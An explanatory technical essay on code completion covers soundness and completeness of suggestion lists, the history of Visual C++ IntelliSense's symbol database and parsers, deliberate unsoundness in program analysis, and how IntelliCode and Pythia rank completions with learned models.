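# Symbol-table code completion and learned code suggestion: which guarantees carry over to AI coding assistants

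## What a completion tool can guarantee

Code completion in a programming editor proposes text to insert at the cursor. In its classic form, the programmer types the start of an expression, the editor lists names, and a keystroke inserts the chosen one. Microsoft introduced the feature in a mainstream product in 1996 as IntelliSense, and most programming editors now have some version of it. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* (Aye and Kaiser, 2020) cites a study of the Eclipse editor in which programmers used completion up to several times a minute, about as often as they copied and pasted.

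Learned tools have since joined the classic ones. Microsoft's IntelliCode puts the classic completion list in a more useful order, and GitHub Copilot and later coding agents use a language model to write new lines and whole programs. A language model is a learned system that produces code by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Classic completion owes its reputation for reliability to static analysis, which means drawing conclusions about a program from its text without running it. How much of that reliability could carry over to a language model depends on what the classic list guarantees, which is narrower than it looks.

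### What the compiler records

A completion tool gets most of its information from the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. *Understand the .NET Compiler Platform SDK model* describes four phases of Microsoft's C# compiler. The parse phase arranges the text into a tree that follows the language's grammar. The declaration phase collects the names that the program and its libraries declare. The bind phase matches each name in the code to one of those declarations, and the emit phase writes out the translated program. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio, uses these phases for features such as "Go to Definition", which relies on the results of binding.

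The declaration phase produces the symbol table, a record of the program's names, with their types and the places where the programmer may use them. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and it determines what one can do with the value. A scope is the stretch of program in which a name refers to a particular declaration; outside it the same name may refer to something else, or to nothing. A toy bank account in Java has all three:

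```java
class Account {
    void deposit(int amount)  { ... }
    void withdraw(int amount) { ... }
    int balance()             { ... }
}

void payIn(Account acct, int x) {
    acct.
}
```

The symbol table for this fragment has an entry for the type `Account` and its three methods (operations that belong to an object). Two of the methods take an `int` (a whole number) and return nothing. The third, `balance()`, takes nothing and returns an `int`. The table also has entries for `acct` and `x`, whose scope ends at the closing brace of `payIn`.

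When the programmer types the dot after `acct`, the editor calls a parser, which works out where the cursor is and what comes just before it, as Microsoft's *Member Completion in a Legacy Language Service* describes. The tool looks up `acct` among the names in scope, finds its type, `Account`, and collects the members of that type. According to *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion* (Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues, 2020), editors traditionally listed these members in alphabetical order: `balance`, `deposit`, `withdraw`. Typing a `d` narrows the list to `deposit`. When the programmer selects it and types the opening bracket, a second pop-up shows the number and types of the arguments.

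All this happens while the program is broken, since `acct.` on its own is not legal Java. The parser behind a completion list must therefore handle errors, and it doesn't always succeed. Microsoft's *IntelliSense in Visual Studio* warns that IntelliSense may stop working when the cursor is below an unfinished function.

Suppose the task is to pay `x` into the account. Three wrong suggestions fail in different ways.

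`acct.getBalance()` calls a method that `Account` does not have. The name is plausible because Java programmers often begin such names with "get". Microsoft's documentation illustrates the matching C# error with a `Person` class that has a `WriteName` method, but the code calls `DisplayName`.

`acct.deposit("ten")` names a real method but passes it text. The compiler finds no match, because a method must have the right name and also accept the given arguments. Microsoft's *15.11.2 Compile-Time Step 2*, a page of an early Java specification, sets out this rule.

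Suppose a programmer writes `acct.withdraw(x)` but meant to write `acct.deposit(x)`. Every type checker accepts the line, because `withdraw` exists, `x` is an `int`, and the two methods take and return the same types. The program then withdraws money it should have deposited.

| Suggestion | Grammatical | Name exists | Types fit | Pays in `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `acct.getBalance()` | yes | no | no | no |
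| `acct.deposit("ten")` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `acct.withdraw(x)` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `acct.deposit(x)` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Soundness and completeness

Let c be the context, meaning the project and the text before and after the cursor. V(c) is the set of continuations that the language accepts at the cursor, and S(c) is the set that the tool offers. The tool is sound if everything it offers is valid (S(c) ⊆ V(c)) and complete if it offers everything valid (V(c) ⊆ S(c)). In the example, V(c) after `acct.` is {`balance`, `deposit`, `withdraw`}, if we count only whole names and ignore the methods that every Java object inherits. A tool that offers only `deposit` is sound but incomplete, while one that offers all three names and `getBalance` is complete but unsound.

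Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, but the value lies in having both. Pelsmaeker, van Antwerpen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language-Parametric Static Semantic Code Completion* that a tool that proposes nothing is trivially sound. By the same reasoning, a tool that proposes every possible string is complete. Aye and Kaiser cite a study of programmers using Google's Dart language, who often used completion as a quick check on their own code. A name's presence in the list shows that it is right only if the list is sound, and its absence shows that something is wrong only if the list is complete.

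V(c) is undefined until we define "valid." *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) starts with a deliberately loose definition, which counts any text that extends a fragment as a completion. It then distinguishes stricter ones that require the program to be grammatical, to compile, or to respect a contract (a stated condition on what a piece of code must do). `acct.getBalance()` and `acct.deposit("ten")` are grammatical but don't compile. `acct.withdraw(x)` compiles but would violate a contract that requires the balance to rise by `x`.

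For completion the natural bar is the compiler's. Write L for the set of programs that compile, b for the text before the cursor, a for the text after it, and ∘ for joining strings. Then

V(c) = { k : b ∘ k ∘ k′ ∘ a ∈ L for some k′ },

or in words, a continuation k is valid if some further text k′ can still make the program compile. Wei, Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Copiloting the Copilots*, call a partial program "feasible" in the same sense.

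"Sound" and "complete" are easy to misread because their meanings vary between sources. In University of Washington teaching material on bug-finding tools, "sound" means no missed bugs and "complete" means no false alarms. This agrees with the usage here if S is read as the set of programs that the bug finder lets through, since a tool that misses no bugs lets only good programs through. Wei and colleagues' usage is harder to reconcile. Their "overall soundness" theorem for Repilot, a tool that repairs programs with a language model, establishes that it never discards a feasible program, which is completeness in terms of V(c) and S(c).

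A ranker reorders S(c) without changing its members, so it is exactly as sound and complete as the list it receives. A free generator, such as a language model writing token by token, fills S(c) from learned probabilities without computing V(c). A filter removes candidates that fail a check, so it can make S(c) sound, but it cannot add valid candidates that were missing. A proof checker applies a narrower V(c), accepting only code that comes with a valid proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Aye and Kaiser conclude that a language model cannot in general guarantee valid output. Penalising invalid suggestions during training would only make them rarer. To guarantee valid suggestions, a model inside an editor has to rank names that some analysis has already validated or pass its output through a filter.

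Classic tools do not always meet the standard. Pelsmaeker and colleagues observe that Visual Studio, Eclipse and IntelliJ by default list the names visible from the cursor and do not stop the programmer from inserting one of the wrong type. Some of this leniency is justified, because after `int n =` the programmer may well want `acct`, which is not a number, to write `acct.balance()`, which returns one.

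JetBrains, the company behind IntelliJ, deliberately offers some completions that are invalid at the cursor. The company's *Code Completion, Episode 1* explains that its editors suggest a parent class's private method, which the code at the cursor may not call, because people want to insert the call at once and change the method's visibility afterwards. The editors also suggest interfaces after the Java keyword `extends`, where a class belongs, because programmers often forget whether a type is a class or an interface and would rather fix the keyword later. In the company's experience, users who ask for correct suggestions in a survey want the opposite when they write code. *In Defense of Soundiness* describes a similar attitude among people who build whole-program analysis tools, who mostly treat soundness as an engineering choice.

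Code completion can be exact, but exactness makes it slower. Pelsmaeker and colleagues derived completion automatically from formal definitions of two small languages, Tiger and ChocoPy, and tested its soundness and completeness on 60,624 cases from 271 programs. The median completion took 422 milliseconds, and completion in some large files took more than four seconds. JetBrains rates a delay of 150 milliseconds as "cool", 300 as "kind of slow" and 1,000 as "terrible".

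### Deterministic, checkable, correct

A tool is deterministic if it gives the same output for the same input and settings, which is unrelated to whether it is sound. A property of code is checkable if a machine can decide whether the code has it. Code is correct if it does what the programmer wanted. Determinism, checkability and correctness can each occur without the others.

The simplest completion tools, such as the one in the text editor Notepad++, suggest every word in the current document. The same document always produces the same list, so the tool is deterministic. But it doesn't check its suggestions, so it offers `getBalance` even if that name appears only in a comment.

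*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws each token at random from a language model's probabilities and rejects any token that cannot lead to a well-typed program, meaning one that the type checker accepts. Two runs may produce different code, such as `acct.deposit(x)` in one and `acct.withdraw(x)` in the other, but both programs pass the type checker if the runs finish. An unconstrained model may also write `acct.deposit(x)` and be correct that time, but nothing has checked the line, and the next run may differ.

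Even classic completion is not fully repeatable. According to Microsoft, IntelliSense for C# moves recently chosen members to the top of the list but doesn't keep them after the session ends, so the order may differ in the next session. In JetBrains' editors, several routines search for candidates in parallel, and the list appears 100 milliseconds after the first of them finds something. The top suggestion can therefore depend on how busy the processor is. The names shown are still valid, but others may be missing when the programmer looks at the list.

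Six properties are worth following from the older tools to the newer ones:

- **The name exists.** The symbol table settles this, provided that it is up to date.
- **The types fit.** A type checker settles this for a finished program.
- **The output is repeatable.** One can run the tool twice on the same input and compare.
- **The origin is traceable.** For any identifier, IntelliSense can display the full declaration, so the programmer sees what the name refers to.
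- **The code does the task.** Tests give evidence, and a proof against a specification gives more; without either, a person has to judge.
- **The code is secure.** A program can call `acct.withdraw(x)` without checking who is asking, pass all its tests, and let a stranger empty the account.

### From a valid name to a finished program

A completion list covers only one of the many steps in writing a program. In the simplest case of a bad suggestion, a real member of the right object doesn't fit the surrounding code. In `int n = acct.`, the usual list includes `deposit`, which returns nothing, and no further text can turn that call into a number. The members of `Account` are therefore a larger set than V(c) at this point, and a tool that offers all of them is unsound by the compiler's standard even though every name on the list exists.

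An ordinary compiler is little help with the half-written line. It reports an error for `acct.deposit(` and an error for `acct.getBalance(`, although only `acct.deposit(` has a future. What a completion tool has to decide is whether the text so far belongs to what Mündler and colleagues call the prefix language of L, the set of all beginnings of valid programs:

Lᵖ = { s : s ∘ s′ ∈ L for some s′ }.

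Mündler and colleagues give the example of a line in TypeScript, a typed relative of JavaScript, that breaks off after `parseInt(num`. The line looks wrong because `parseInt` requires text and `num` is a number, but it can still be completed correctly as `num.toString()` is text. To find such a completion, the checker has to search for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one, and these chains can grow without limit. Mündler and colleagues limit the search, giving up some completeness to keep soundness. The checker never accepts code that can't be completed into a well-typed program, but it sometimes rejects unusual programs that are valid.

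Pelsmaeker and colleagues note that a complete tool lets a programmer build any valid program by repeated completion, but that the process may never produce a finished program. For example, a programmer who fills an expression gap with a sum now has two gaps, one on each side of the plus sign, and can keep adding sums indefinitely without choosing anything outside V(c).

A checker may also have no answer. Wei and colleagues let their completion engine return "unknown", for example when the programmer is inventing a name for a new variable. They note that an engine that always returns "unknown" meets their formal definition of strictness, even though it would block no programs, good or bad. Repilot has the same limitation. It prunes only tokens that cannot lead to a valid program, but Wei and colleagues do not guarantee that it produces a valid repair every time.

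A finished program that compiles may still not do what the programmer wanted. Wei and colleagues call a repair "plausible" if it passes all the tests, and "correct" only if it is equivalent in meaning to the developer's own fix, which they checked by hand for each plausible repair. `acct.withdraw(x)` is plausible in this sense if no test checks the balance afterwards.

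## IntelliSense and the Visual C++ symbol database

IntelliSense began with Visual Basic, where completion was fairly easy to build. On 28 October Microsoft (1996) announced Visual Basic 5.0, Control Creation Edition, which included a "new intelligent code editor". According to Microsoft's *Features of the Visual Basic Control Creation Edition* (1996), a keystroke completed a word once the programmer had typed enough letters to make it distinct, so `msg` became `MsgBox`. After a dot, the editor listed the object's properties and methods, and after an equals sign it listed the constants the property could take.

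These lists worked for components written by Microsoft, by other companies and by the programmer. All these components followed the Component Object Model (COM), a Microsoft standard under which every component carries a description of its interface. The editor could read the names and types from that description instead of working them out from source code.

C++ programs carry no such description. They consist of source files and headers, which hold shared declarations that source files include with an `#include` line. Before the compiler analyses this text, a preprocessor replaces macros (names that stand for other text) and drops passages ruled out by conditions such as `#ifdef`, so the same header can declare different things depending on where it is included. In Microsoft's *Intellisense in VC++*, a member of the Visual C++ team told a reader that completion was worse for C++ than for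 C# partly because of the preprocessor, but more because of the compiler. Parts of the compiler were more than 20 years old and dated from a time when nobody expected a compiler to support an editor.

### The NCB store

Visual C++ indexed programs long before it had IntelliSense. The compiler could write a browse file that recorded definitions, references and calls, but only for code that compiled, and *Live Source Browsing in Visual C++* (Jabes and Limaye) reports that this added 10 to 15 percent to build time. *IntelliSense History, Part 1* (Springfield, 2007), written by a Visual C++ architect, describes an alternative that did not need a build. Version 4.0 introduced a separate parser that stored its results in an NCB ("no compile browse") file, which supplied Class View, a window that lists a program's classes and their members. Version 6.0 added a better parser, called FEACP, and with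 it the first IntelliSense for C++.

FEACP was the existing compiler with large parts switched off. Hall (2009) recalls in *Dev10 Is Just The Beginning* that the team had considered writing a new front end (the part of a compiler that reads and analyses source code) but judged C++ too complex for that. Processors ran at about 100 megahertz and the completion list had to appear within 100 milliseconds, so the team also removed any analysis that seemed inessential.

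Chardon (2005), in *IntelliSense Support in Visual C++*, sets out how the pieces worked together:

1. The programmer opens a project, and the editor loads the parser with the project's compiler options.
2. The parser reads the code and fills the NCB store with what it finds.
3. When a file changes, the parser reads the affected files again in the background and updates the store.
4. When the programmer types a dot after an object, the editor queries the store and lists the object's members.

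When code was unfinished, FEACP had to assume a meaning for it and continue. Chardon concedes that the more malformed the code was, the less accurate the information became. After an error it couldn't recover from, the parser stopped parsing the rest of the file, and the programmer got no completion there.

Large projects had two further problems. When someone edited a common header, the parser had to read every file that depended on it again, which could take a long time. And to save time, it read the header itself only once and used the result everywhere. Suppose the bank account from the previous section is now a C++ class in a shared header:

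```cpp
class Account {
public:
    void deposit(int amount);
    void withdraw(int amount);
    int balance();
#ifdef AUDIT
    void freeze();
#endif
};
```

Two programs use this header, one for tellers and one for inspectors. Only the inspectors' program defines `AUDIT`, so `acct.freeze()` compiles only there. If the parser happens to read the header as part of the tellers' program, the store lacks `freeze` and the inspectors' list is incomplete; if it reads the header as part of the inspectors' program, the tellers' list is unsound because it offers `freeze`. A single stored copy of the header can't be correct for both programs. Visual C++ engineers called this the "multi-mod" problem.

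### A database and a compiler front end

The NCB store served both features that need exact information about the file on the screen and features that need a quick index of the whole project. Jabes (2009), in *Rebuilding Intellisense*, explains that combining these two uses reduced precision and caused constant re-reading of code. The team separated them for Visual Studio 2010.

The index became an SQL database, stored in an SDF file. A new "tag parser" fills it. Miceli (2009), in *Tag Parsing C++*, calls this a fuzzy parser because it compares code with the patterns that declarations usually follow and doesn't check the full grammar of C++. It builds no symbol table, recognises only the built-in types and doesn't open the headers that a file includes. Given `void deposit(Money amount);`, it records a function called `deposit` and the position of each part, whether or not a type `Money` exists.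 Where `#ifdef` splits the code, the parser reads every branch, so `freeze` always goes into the database. In return for these limits, the parser rereads one file instead of hundreds when a header changes.

*Exploring the Visual C++ Browse Database* (Springfield, 2010) shows how to open and query the database. Its `code_items` table has a row for every declaration and definition in the source, and the query `select * from code_items where kind=1` returns all the classes. The `symbols` table is empty because the team had reserved it for possible future use. The Visual Studio 2010 symbol database was thus an index of declarations and did not contain the resolved names and types found in a compiler's symbol table.

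Visual Studio runs a full compiler front end on the open file. *IntelliSense, Part 2 (The Future)* (Springfield, 2008) describes how Microsoft planned for the front end to work. When the programmer opened a source file, it would parse the file and all its headers, using the project's actual compiler options. Springfield expected this to take no more than a second or two for most files, after which the front end would reparse only the edited parts. Microsoft licensed the front end from Edison Design Group.

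| Feature in Visual Studio 2010 | Where its information comes from |
|---|---|
| Class View, Navigation Bar, Call Hierarchy, Go To Definition | database |
| Member list, parameter help, Quick Info (details of the name under the mouse) | compiler front end |
| Underlining of errors | compiler front end |
| Find All References | database for candidates; front end, if switched on, to confirm them |

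The confirming step in the last row makes results exact, but it is slow. According to Microsoft's *IntelliSense/Browsing options in VC++ 2010*, the team turned it off by default late in development because they could not make it fast enough. Unless the programmer changed the setting, Find All References showed plain text matches.

Switching off the database also switched off nearly all of IntelliSense, even though the front end supplied the names in the member list. This may be why Microsoft's more recent guide, *Configure a C++ project for IntelliSense*, refers loosely to a database that "powers all the IntelliSense features". Microsoft's list of current options shows that Visual Studio 2026 still has separate settings for browsing and navigation.

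### Is the list correct by construction?

Engineers call a product correct by construction if the way they make it rules out errors. A completion list can come close, at least in validity, if the tool derives it from the language's formal rules, as Pelsmaeker and colleagues' tool does.

The Visual C++ database can't support such a claim. It contains `freeze` for both tellers and inspectors, along with functions whose types may not exist, so a member list drawn from it alone would be unsound in the tellers' program. Any guarantee the list has comes from the compiler analysis of the current file, which expands the macros, resolves the type of `acct` and looks up its members in a real symbol table.

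Even this guarantee is weaker than Hall expected. In January 2009 Hall described a design in which the same compiler would serve the editor and build the program. He argued that IntelliSense would therefore match the compiler's "five nines" of accuracy, and that any error it underlined would be a real one. By May, Jabes was describing the licensed front end instead. Visual Studio now had two analyses of C++, one for the editor and one for the build, written by different companies. A suggestion that is valid under the editor's analysis compiles only if the build compiler also accepts it. The licensed front end may well have been better at handling unusual C++, as Jabes argued, but the build compiler's accuracy no longer guaranteed that IntelliSense was accurate.

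The member list also doesn't guarantee that the program will compile, since it still offers `deposit` after `int n = acct.` *Principled Syntactic Code Completion using Placeholders* calls existing completion systems that insert code templates "neither complete nor sound" because some templates make the program invalid, which is a harsher judgement than IntelliSense's member list deserves. For IntelliSense, it is fair to say that the front end has found a declaration of each listed member under the current project settings. That is useful, but "correct by construction" is too strong a description of it.

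### How a static list goes wrong

The simplest failure is an out-of-date index. Microsoft's *FIX: Delete Files from Project Doesn't Update IntelliSense* describes how to produce one in Visual C++ 6.0. The programmer puts a class `CTest` in a header, deletes the header from the project, and types `test.` after declaring an object of that class elsewhere. IntelliSense still lists the class's members. Microsoft fixed this in the next version, but Shao (2006), in *What's New in Visual C++ 2005 IntelliSense?*, reports that the store in that version kept names from a header even after the programmer removed its `#include` line. Visual C++ 2005 removed those names.

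Visual Studio can still be slow to notice changes made outside it. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, it may take up to an hour to notice changes from a `git pull`, which can replace many files at once. The 2010 edition checked file dates every 60 minutes by default. In both cases the programmer can start a rescan manually.

Macros cause subtler errors. Microsoft's *Two IntelliSense limitations will occur when you work with macro definitions* gives the example of `TEST_FUNC`, a macro for the function `Test`. In Visual C++ 6.0, typing `Test(` displayed the function's parameters, but typing `TEST_FUNC(` displayed nothing, although the compiler treats the two the same. If the code declared two versions of a function under `#ifdef` and the project didn't define the macro being tested, IntelliSense showed the first version, regardless of which one the compiler would use. Visual C++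 2005 read only the active branch, but still kept just one version of each header.

The front end of 2010 expands macros properly, while the tag parser mostly ignores them. Miceli's example is this line from a Windows program:

```cpp
STDMETHOD(OnDocWindowActivate)(BOOL fActivate)
```

Only a reader who knows what the `STDMETHOD` macro stands for can tell that code using it declares a function. The tag parser may skip such code, and the editor may then offer to create a function that already exists. Miceli explains that the team didn't want the parser to look up macros in the database because that would have made the parser heavier and tied it to project settings. Programmers can instead list the troublesome macros in a "hint file" that the parser reads first.

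Templates, which are pieces of C++ code written for types that the programmer will name later, leave even a perfect front end short of information:

```cpp
template <class T>
void payIn(T& acct, int x) {
    acct.
}
```

Here `T` may be `Account` or any other type, so there is no single list of members to show. JetBrains' *Coding Assistance in C++* says that completion may be unavailable in such code unless the template gives a default type that the tool can use. *Announcing Template IntelliSense* (Uhlenhuth, 2018) describes how Visual Studio lets the programmer supply a sample type. If the programmer enters `Account`, the editor offers `deposit`, which is correct for that type. Another programmer can still use `payIn` with a type that has no `deposit`, and that program won't compile.

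A member can also exist but be inaccessible, as a private member is to code outside its class. The manual for Visual C++ 6.0, Microsoft's *About Automatic Statement Completion*, advertised "quick access to valid member functions or variables". But Microsoft's *BUG: IntelliSense Limitations with C++ Classes* shows the same version listing a private function and a private variable to outside code, and the compiler rejecting both with error C2248. According to Microsoft's *Visual C++ IntelliSense features*, the list now initially shows only accessible members. The programmer can press Ctrl+J to add the inaccessible ones, which makes the list unsound, and invoke the list again to widen it further.

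Wrong project settings are harder to spot, because every part of the tool may be working as designed. The front end needs the locations of the headers and the macros that the build defines. Microsoft's *Configuring C++ IntelliSense and Browsing* says these settings affect accuracy most, and warns that a project built outside Visual Studio may compile cleanly while the editor underlines errors in it. In the bank example, the inspectors' build may define `AUDIT` in a script that the editor never reads. The editor then leaves `freeze` off the list and marks a call to it as an error, although the program compiles.

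Even with perfect settings, V(c), the set of valid continuations, depends on the build configuration as well as the text around the cursor. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a program for both Android and iOS has a line that uses the name `BYE`, which only the iOS version defines, so the line compiles for iOS and fails for Android. Visual Studio shows a red underline for an error in the active version and a purple one for an error in the other. In November 2026, a post on Microsoft's *C++ Team Blog* still listed compiler options, include paths and macros as the information that C++ analysis needs. The post described the needs of a language server that Microsoft also offers to AI coding agents.

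In Python, the missing information may not be anywhere in the source:

```python
def pay_in(acct, x):
    acct.
```

Python doesn't require the programmer to declare the type of `acct`, so an editor often has to guess which members it will have. A completion tool can use a type annotation if there is one, or look at how other code calls `pay_in`, but a later caller may pass something else. The compiler accepts any name after the dot, and if the member doesn't exist, the program fails only when the line runs. Almost every suggestion is therefore valid to the compiler, but the programmer needs one that will exist at run time.

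### Soundiness

This kind of guessing is normal in program analysis. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Benjamin Livshits and nine other researchers, argues that the field should admit it. The researchers wrote that every realistic whole-program analysis tool that they knew of deliberately made unsound choices.

In the manifesto, an analysis is "sound" if its result covers everything the program could do. Smaragdakis (2016), a co-author, notes that for a dynamic analysis, which watches the program run, the word usually means the tool reports only real bugs.

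A few language features cause the difficulty. JavaScript's `eval` function runs text as code. If the text comes from a user or a network, the analysis can't tell what it will do. To stay sound, the analysis has to assume that the text could change any variable and define any function, so it can conclude very little about the rest of the program. The results become vague and very large, which slows the analysis down. Java has a similar feature, `Class.forName(str)`, which finds a class from a name held in a text variable. In a lecture, Smaragdakis says that treating the result as any possible class would be too imprecise.

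Most tools therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can work out its text in advance. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it covers most of the language soundly and makes specific, well-understood exceptions. An analysis can rarely do without such exceptions, because few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` completely. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) lists the benefits of accepting unsoundness as more automation, more speed, fewer false alarms and less need for programmers to annotate their code.

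How much of this applies to a completion list depends on the language. The manifesto's claim concerns tools that analyse whole programs, and a footnote distinguishes type systems because they can check one piece of a program at a time. A C++ or Java editor can usually read the type of `acct` from its declaration, while a Python or JavaScript editor may have to trace what the whole program might do. In `pay_in`, a list guaranteed to be safe would contain only the members shared by every object a caller could pass, which may be almost none. A complete list would contain every member that any of those objects might have. An editor that infers `Account` from the existing calls will sometimes be wrong, but its list is more useful than either extreme.

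The manifesto includes auto-complete among the applications that can tolerate unsoundness, and this seems right as long as a programmer reads the list of suggestions. A wrong name wastes a few seconds or causes a compiler error. The tag parser's mistakes are similarly minor. It ignores soundness almost entirely and still usually takes the programmer to the right declaration.

The authors also ask researchers to state their exceptions openly. Microsoft had done something similar for Visual C++ 6.0 with *INFO: Limitations of IntelliSense in Visual C++ 6.0*, an index of seven articles on IntelliSense's most common failures, including those involving macros, templates and deleted files.

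### What the programmer still gets

Despite these exceptions, the programmer gets a short list and can inspect the declaration behind each name. Hovering over a variable also shows which header defines its type, which makes it easier to find the code that shows whether to call `deposit` or `withdraw`.

When the list is wrong, the programmer can often find out why. Suppose the editor can't find a header that the build finds. Microsoft's configuration guide recommends logging the exact options that the front end receives. If the project settings contain `$(MyVariable)\Include` but the log shows `\Include`, then `MyVariable` had no value and the editor has been looking in the wrong folder. Setting the variable correctly fixes the search path and every suggestion that depended on those headers.

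Shao writes that before 2005 users could do little to diagnose a failure, so they deleted the NCB file and reopened the project. This often worked, because the parser could rebuild everything in the file from the source code.

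## IntelliCode: a learned order for a static list

Static analysis can find the names that belong on a completion list, but it provides little information about which one the programmer wants. This hardly matters when there are three methods, as in `Account`, but it does matter with a large library. *Pythia* (Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows the alphabetical list for PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, which starts with `Argument`, `ArgumentSpec` and `Block`. Scrolling through such a list is often slower than typing the full name. Typing the first few letters shortens the list, but the programmer has to know how the name begins.

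Microsoft started work on a better order in 2018. According to its *IntelliCode Completions*, the project began by recommending members of a class based on the code around the cursor. Microsoft (2019) announced the general release of the resulting tool, IntelliCode, in May 2019 for C# and XAML, a language for describing screen layouts. The C++, JavaScript and TypeScript versions were still previews. IntelliCode could later write whole lines too, but its original feature only sorts the list. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio IntelliCode*, the recommended members appear in a new section at the top of the completion list, each with a star beside it.

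### Sorting without adding

When the programmer types the dot after `acct`, static analysis produces the candidate set S(c) as before. A model then scores each candidate using the surrounding code, and the editor moves the highest-scoring ones to the top.

Sorting cannot make a sound list unsound, because the condition for soundness, S(c) ⊆ V(c), does not depend on order. Even if the model scores `balance`, `deposit` and `withdraw` badly, the list still contains those three names and no others. Any part of a sound list is also sound, so an editor could show only the five highest-scoring names without losing soundness, but the list might no longer be complete. IntelliCode avoids this problem by adding its starred section to the ordinary list instead of replacing that list.

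By the same argument, sorting cannot make an unsound list sound. After `int n = acct.`, a model trained on many similar lines will probably put `balance` first, and the programmer may never notice that the list also includes `deposit`, which doesn't fit. But on an unusual line, the model could just as well star `deposit`.

### From counting calls to reading code

The simplest improvement on alphabetical order is to rank members by how often programmers use them. Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues found that even crude context makes these counts more useful. For TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, the most frequent name outside `if` conditions was `tf.float32`, a type of number, while inside them it was `tf.context.in_graph_mode`, which tests what mode the library is in. They therefore built a second version of the popularity list with separate counts for names inside and outside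 `if` conditions.

IntelliCode's first model was a Markov chain, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the last few items. It needs only a table of how often each item has followed them in the past. Suppose a Python program calls `os.path.isfile` to check that a file exists and then `os.remove` to delete it. In Svyatkovskiy and colleagues' data, the next call to a file-handling function was `os.rename` or `shutil.move` 22 percent of the time, although there were more than 30 functions to choose from.

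Usage frequencies can't help rank names that were never counted. Microsoft's *AI-assisted IntelliSense for your team's codebase* (2019) explains that the basic C# model was trained on more than 3,000 popular open-source projects and did not cover a team's own types. A bank's own `Account` class, for example, would get no useful ranking. Microsoft let teams train an additional model on their own code and retrain it automatically whenever the code changed. This gave teams another thing to keep up to date, but a stale ranking is less harmful than a stale symbol database. If someone deletes `withdraw` and the model still ranks it highly, the name won't appear, because the model only reorders names that static analysis supplies.

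The next model, Pythia, was a neural network that Microsoft built for Python and shipped in IntelliCode for Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The training and test data came from 2,700 popular Python projects on GitHub and contained 15.8 million method calls. For each call, Pythia took up to 1,000 tokens of the preceding code as input, in an order taken from the program's syntax tree. It replaced variable names with their inferred types, so it made no difference whether a programmer called a variable `acct` or `a`.

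Svyatkovskiy and colleagues kept 30 percent of the projects for testing and checked how often each method put the name that the programmer had actually written at the top of the list, or among the first five:

| Order | Right name first | Right name in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 36% | 47% |
| Most popular | 38% | 64% |
| Most popular, counted separately inside `if` conditions | 40% | 67% |
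| Markov chain | 58% | 83% |
| Pythia | 71% | 92% |

Pythia beat the Markov chain partly because the chain could make no prediction when type inference failed. The gain also varied between libraries. For Python's built-in lists, the Markov chain's first five suggestions included the right name 98 percent of the time, and Pythia added one percentage point. For TensorFlow, Pythia raised that figure from 51 to 75 percent. To fit the model on ordinary computers, Microsoft stored its values less precisely, which cut its size from 152 to 38 megabytes and its top-five accuracy from 92 to 89 percent.

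Pythia scored a fixed vocabulary of names from its training data instead of only sorting the static list. The vocabulary included only tokens that occurred at least 500 times in that data. The scoring did not restrict the model to members of the object before the dot, so a starred name from Pythia is certain to be on the static list only if the editor checks it against that list.

### Scoring only the valid names

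In 2020 Svyatkovskiy and colleagues built the static list into the model, so that training and scoring both use the candidates that static analysis supplies for each position in the code. Their best model used about 6 megabytes of memory, took 8 milliseconds per completion, and had the right name in its first five suggestions 90 percent of the time.

The model first turns the last 80 tokens before the cursor into a list of numbers, h, which summarises the context. It turns each candidate name s into another list of numbers, E(s). The probability it gives to candidate sₖ is

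P(sₖ | c) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ = (W h)ᵀ E(sₖ) + bₖ.

W is a learned table that converts the summary into the same form as the names. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a high score when name and context fit together. bₖ is a bonus for names that are popular everywhere. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues set it to zero for models that use static candidates, so that the models could rank names that had never occurred in training. The whole formula, called a softmax, turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

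Suppose that after `acct.` the model gives `deposit` a score of 2, `withdraw` 1 and `balance` 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives:

| Candidate | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `deposit` | 2 | 0.67 |
| `withdraw` | 1 | 0.24 |
| `balance` | 0 | 0.09 |

The invented method `getBalance` gets no probability, because the sum runs only over S(c). A model with a fixed vocabulary can give it probability if the vocabulary contains it. If `getBalance` scores 3, its exponential is 20.09, and its probability is 0.64 when we count only `getBalance` and the names in S(c). The probability of `deposit` drops to 0.24. An editor could delete `getBalance` afterwards to restore the original order, but it could not add `deposit` if the vocabulary lacked it.

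Most of the 2020 models also split names into parts. In `array_inner_product = array1.`, the variable's name suggests that the programmer is about to call `dot`, which computes an inner product. The full name probably never appeared in the model's training data, but `array`, `inner` and `product` each did. Splitting names also gives the model some information about methods that weren't in its training data.

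### Static candidates against a fixed vocabulary

To find out how much the static list contributed, Svyatkovskiy and colleagues compared two models that differed mainly in where their candidates came from. The data again came from 2,700 Python projects, but with duplicate files removed, and contained 7.4 million completions. Both models treated names as whole units and summarised the context with a gated recurrent unit, a small neural network that reads tokens one at a time. "Recall at one" is the share of cases in which the right name came first, and "recall at five" is the share in which it was among the first five.

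| Candidates | Model size | Recall at one | Recall at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | about 3 MB | 53.0% | 72.5% |
| Static analysis | about 3 MB | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Fixed vocabulary | about 50 MB | 55.9% | 76.6% |
| Static analysis | about 50 MB | 68.8% | 87.9% |

Static candidates added 11 to 13 percentage points in every comparison, and the small model with them beat the large model without them. The static candidates were useful even without a neural network. A baseline that ranked them by popularity, ignoring the surrounding code, had a recall at five of 72.0 percent, almost the same as the small neural model with a fixed vocabulary.

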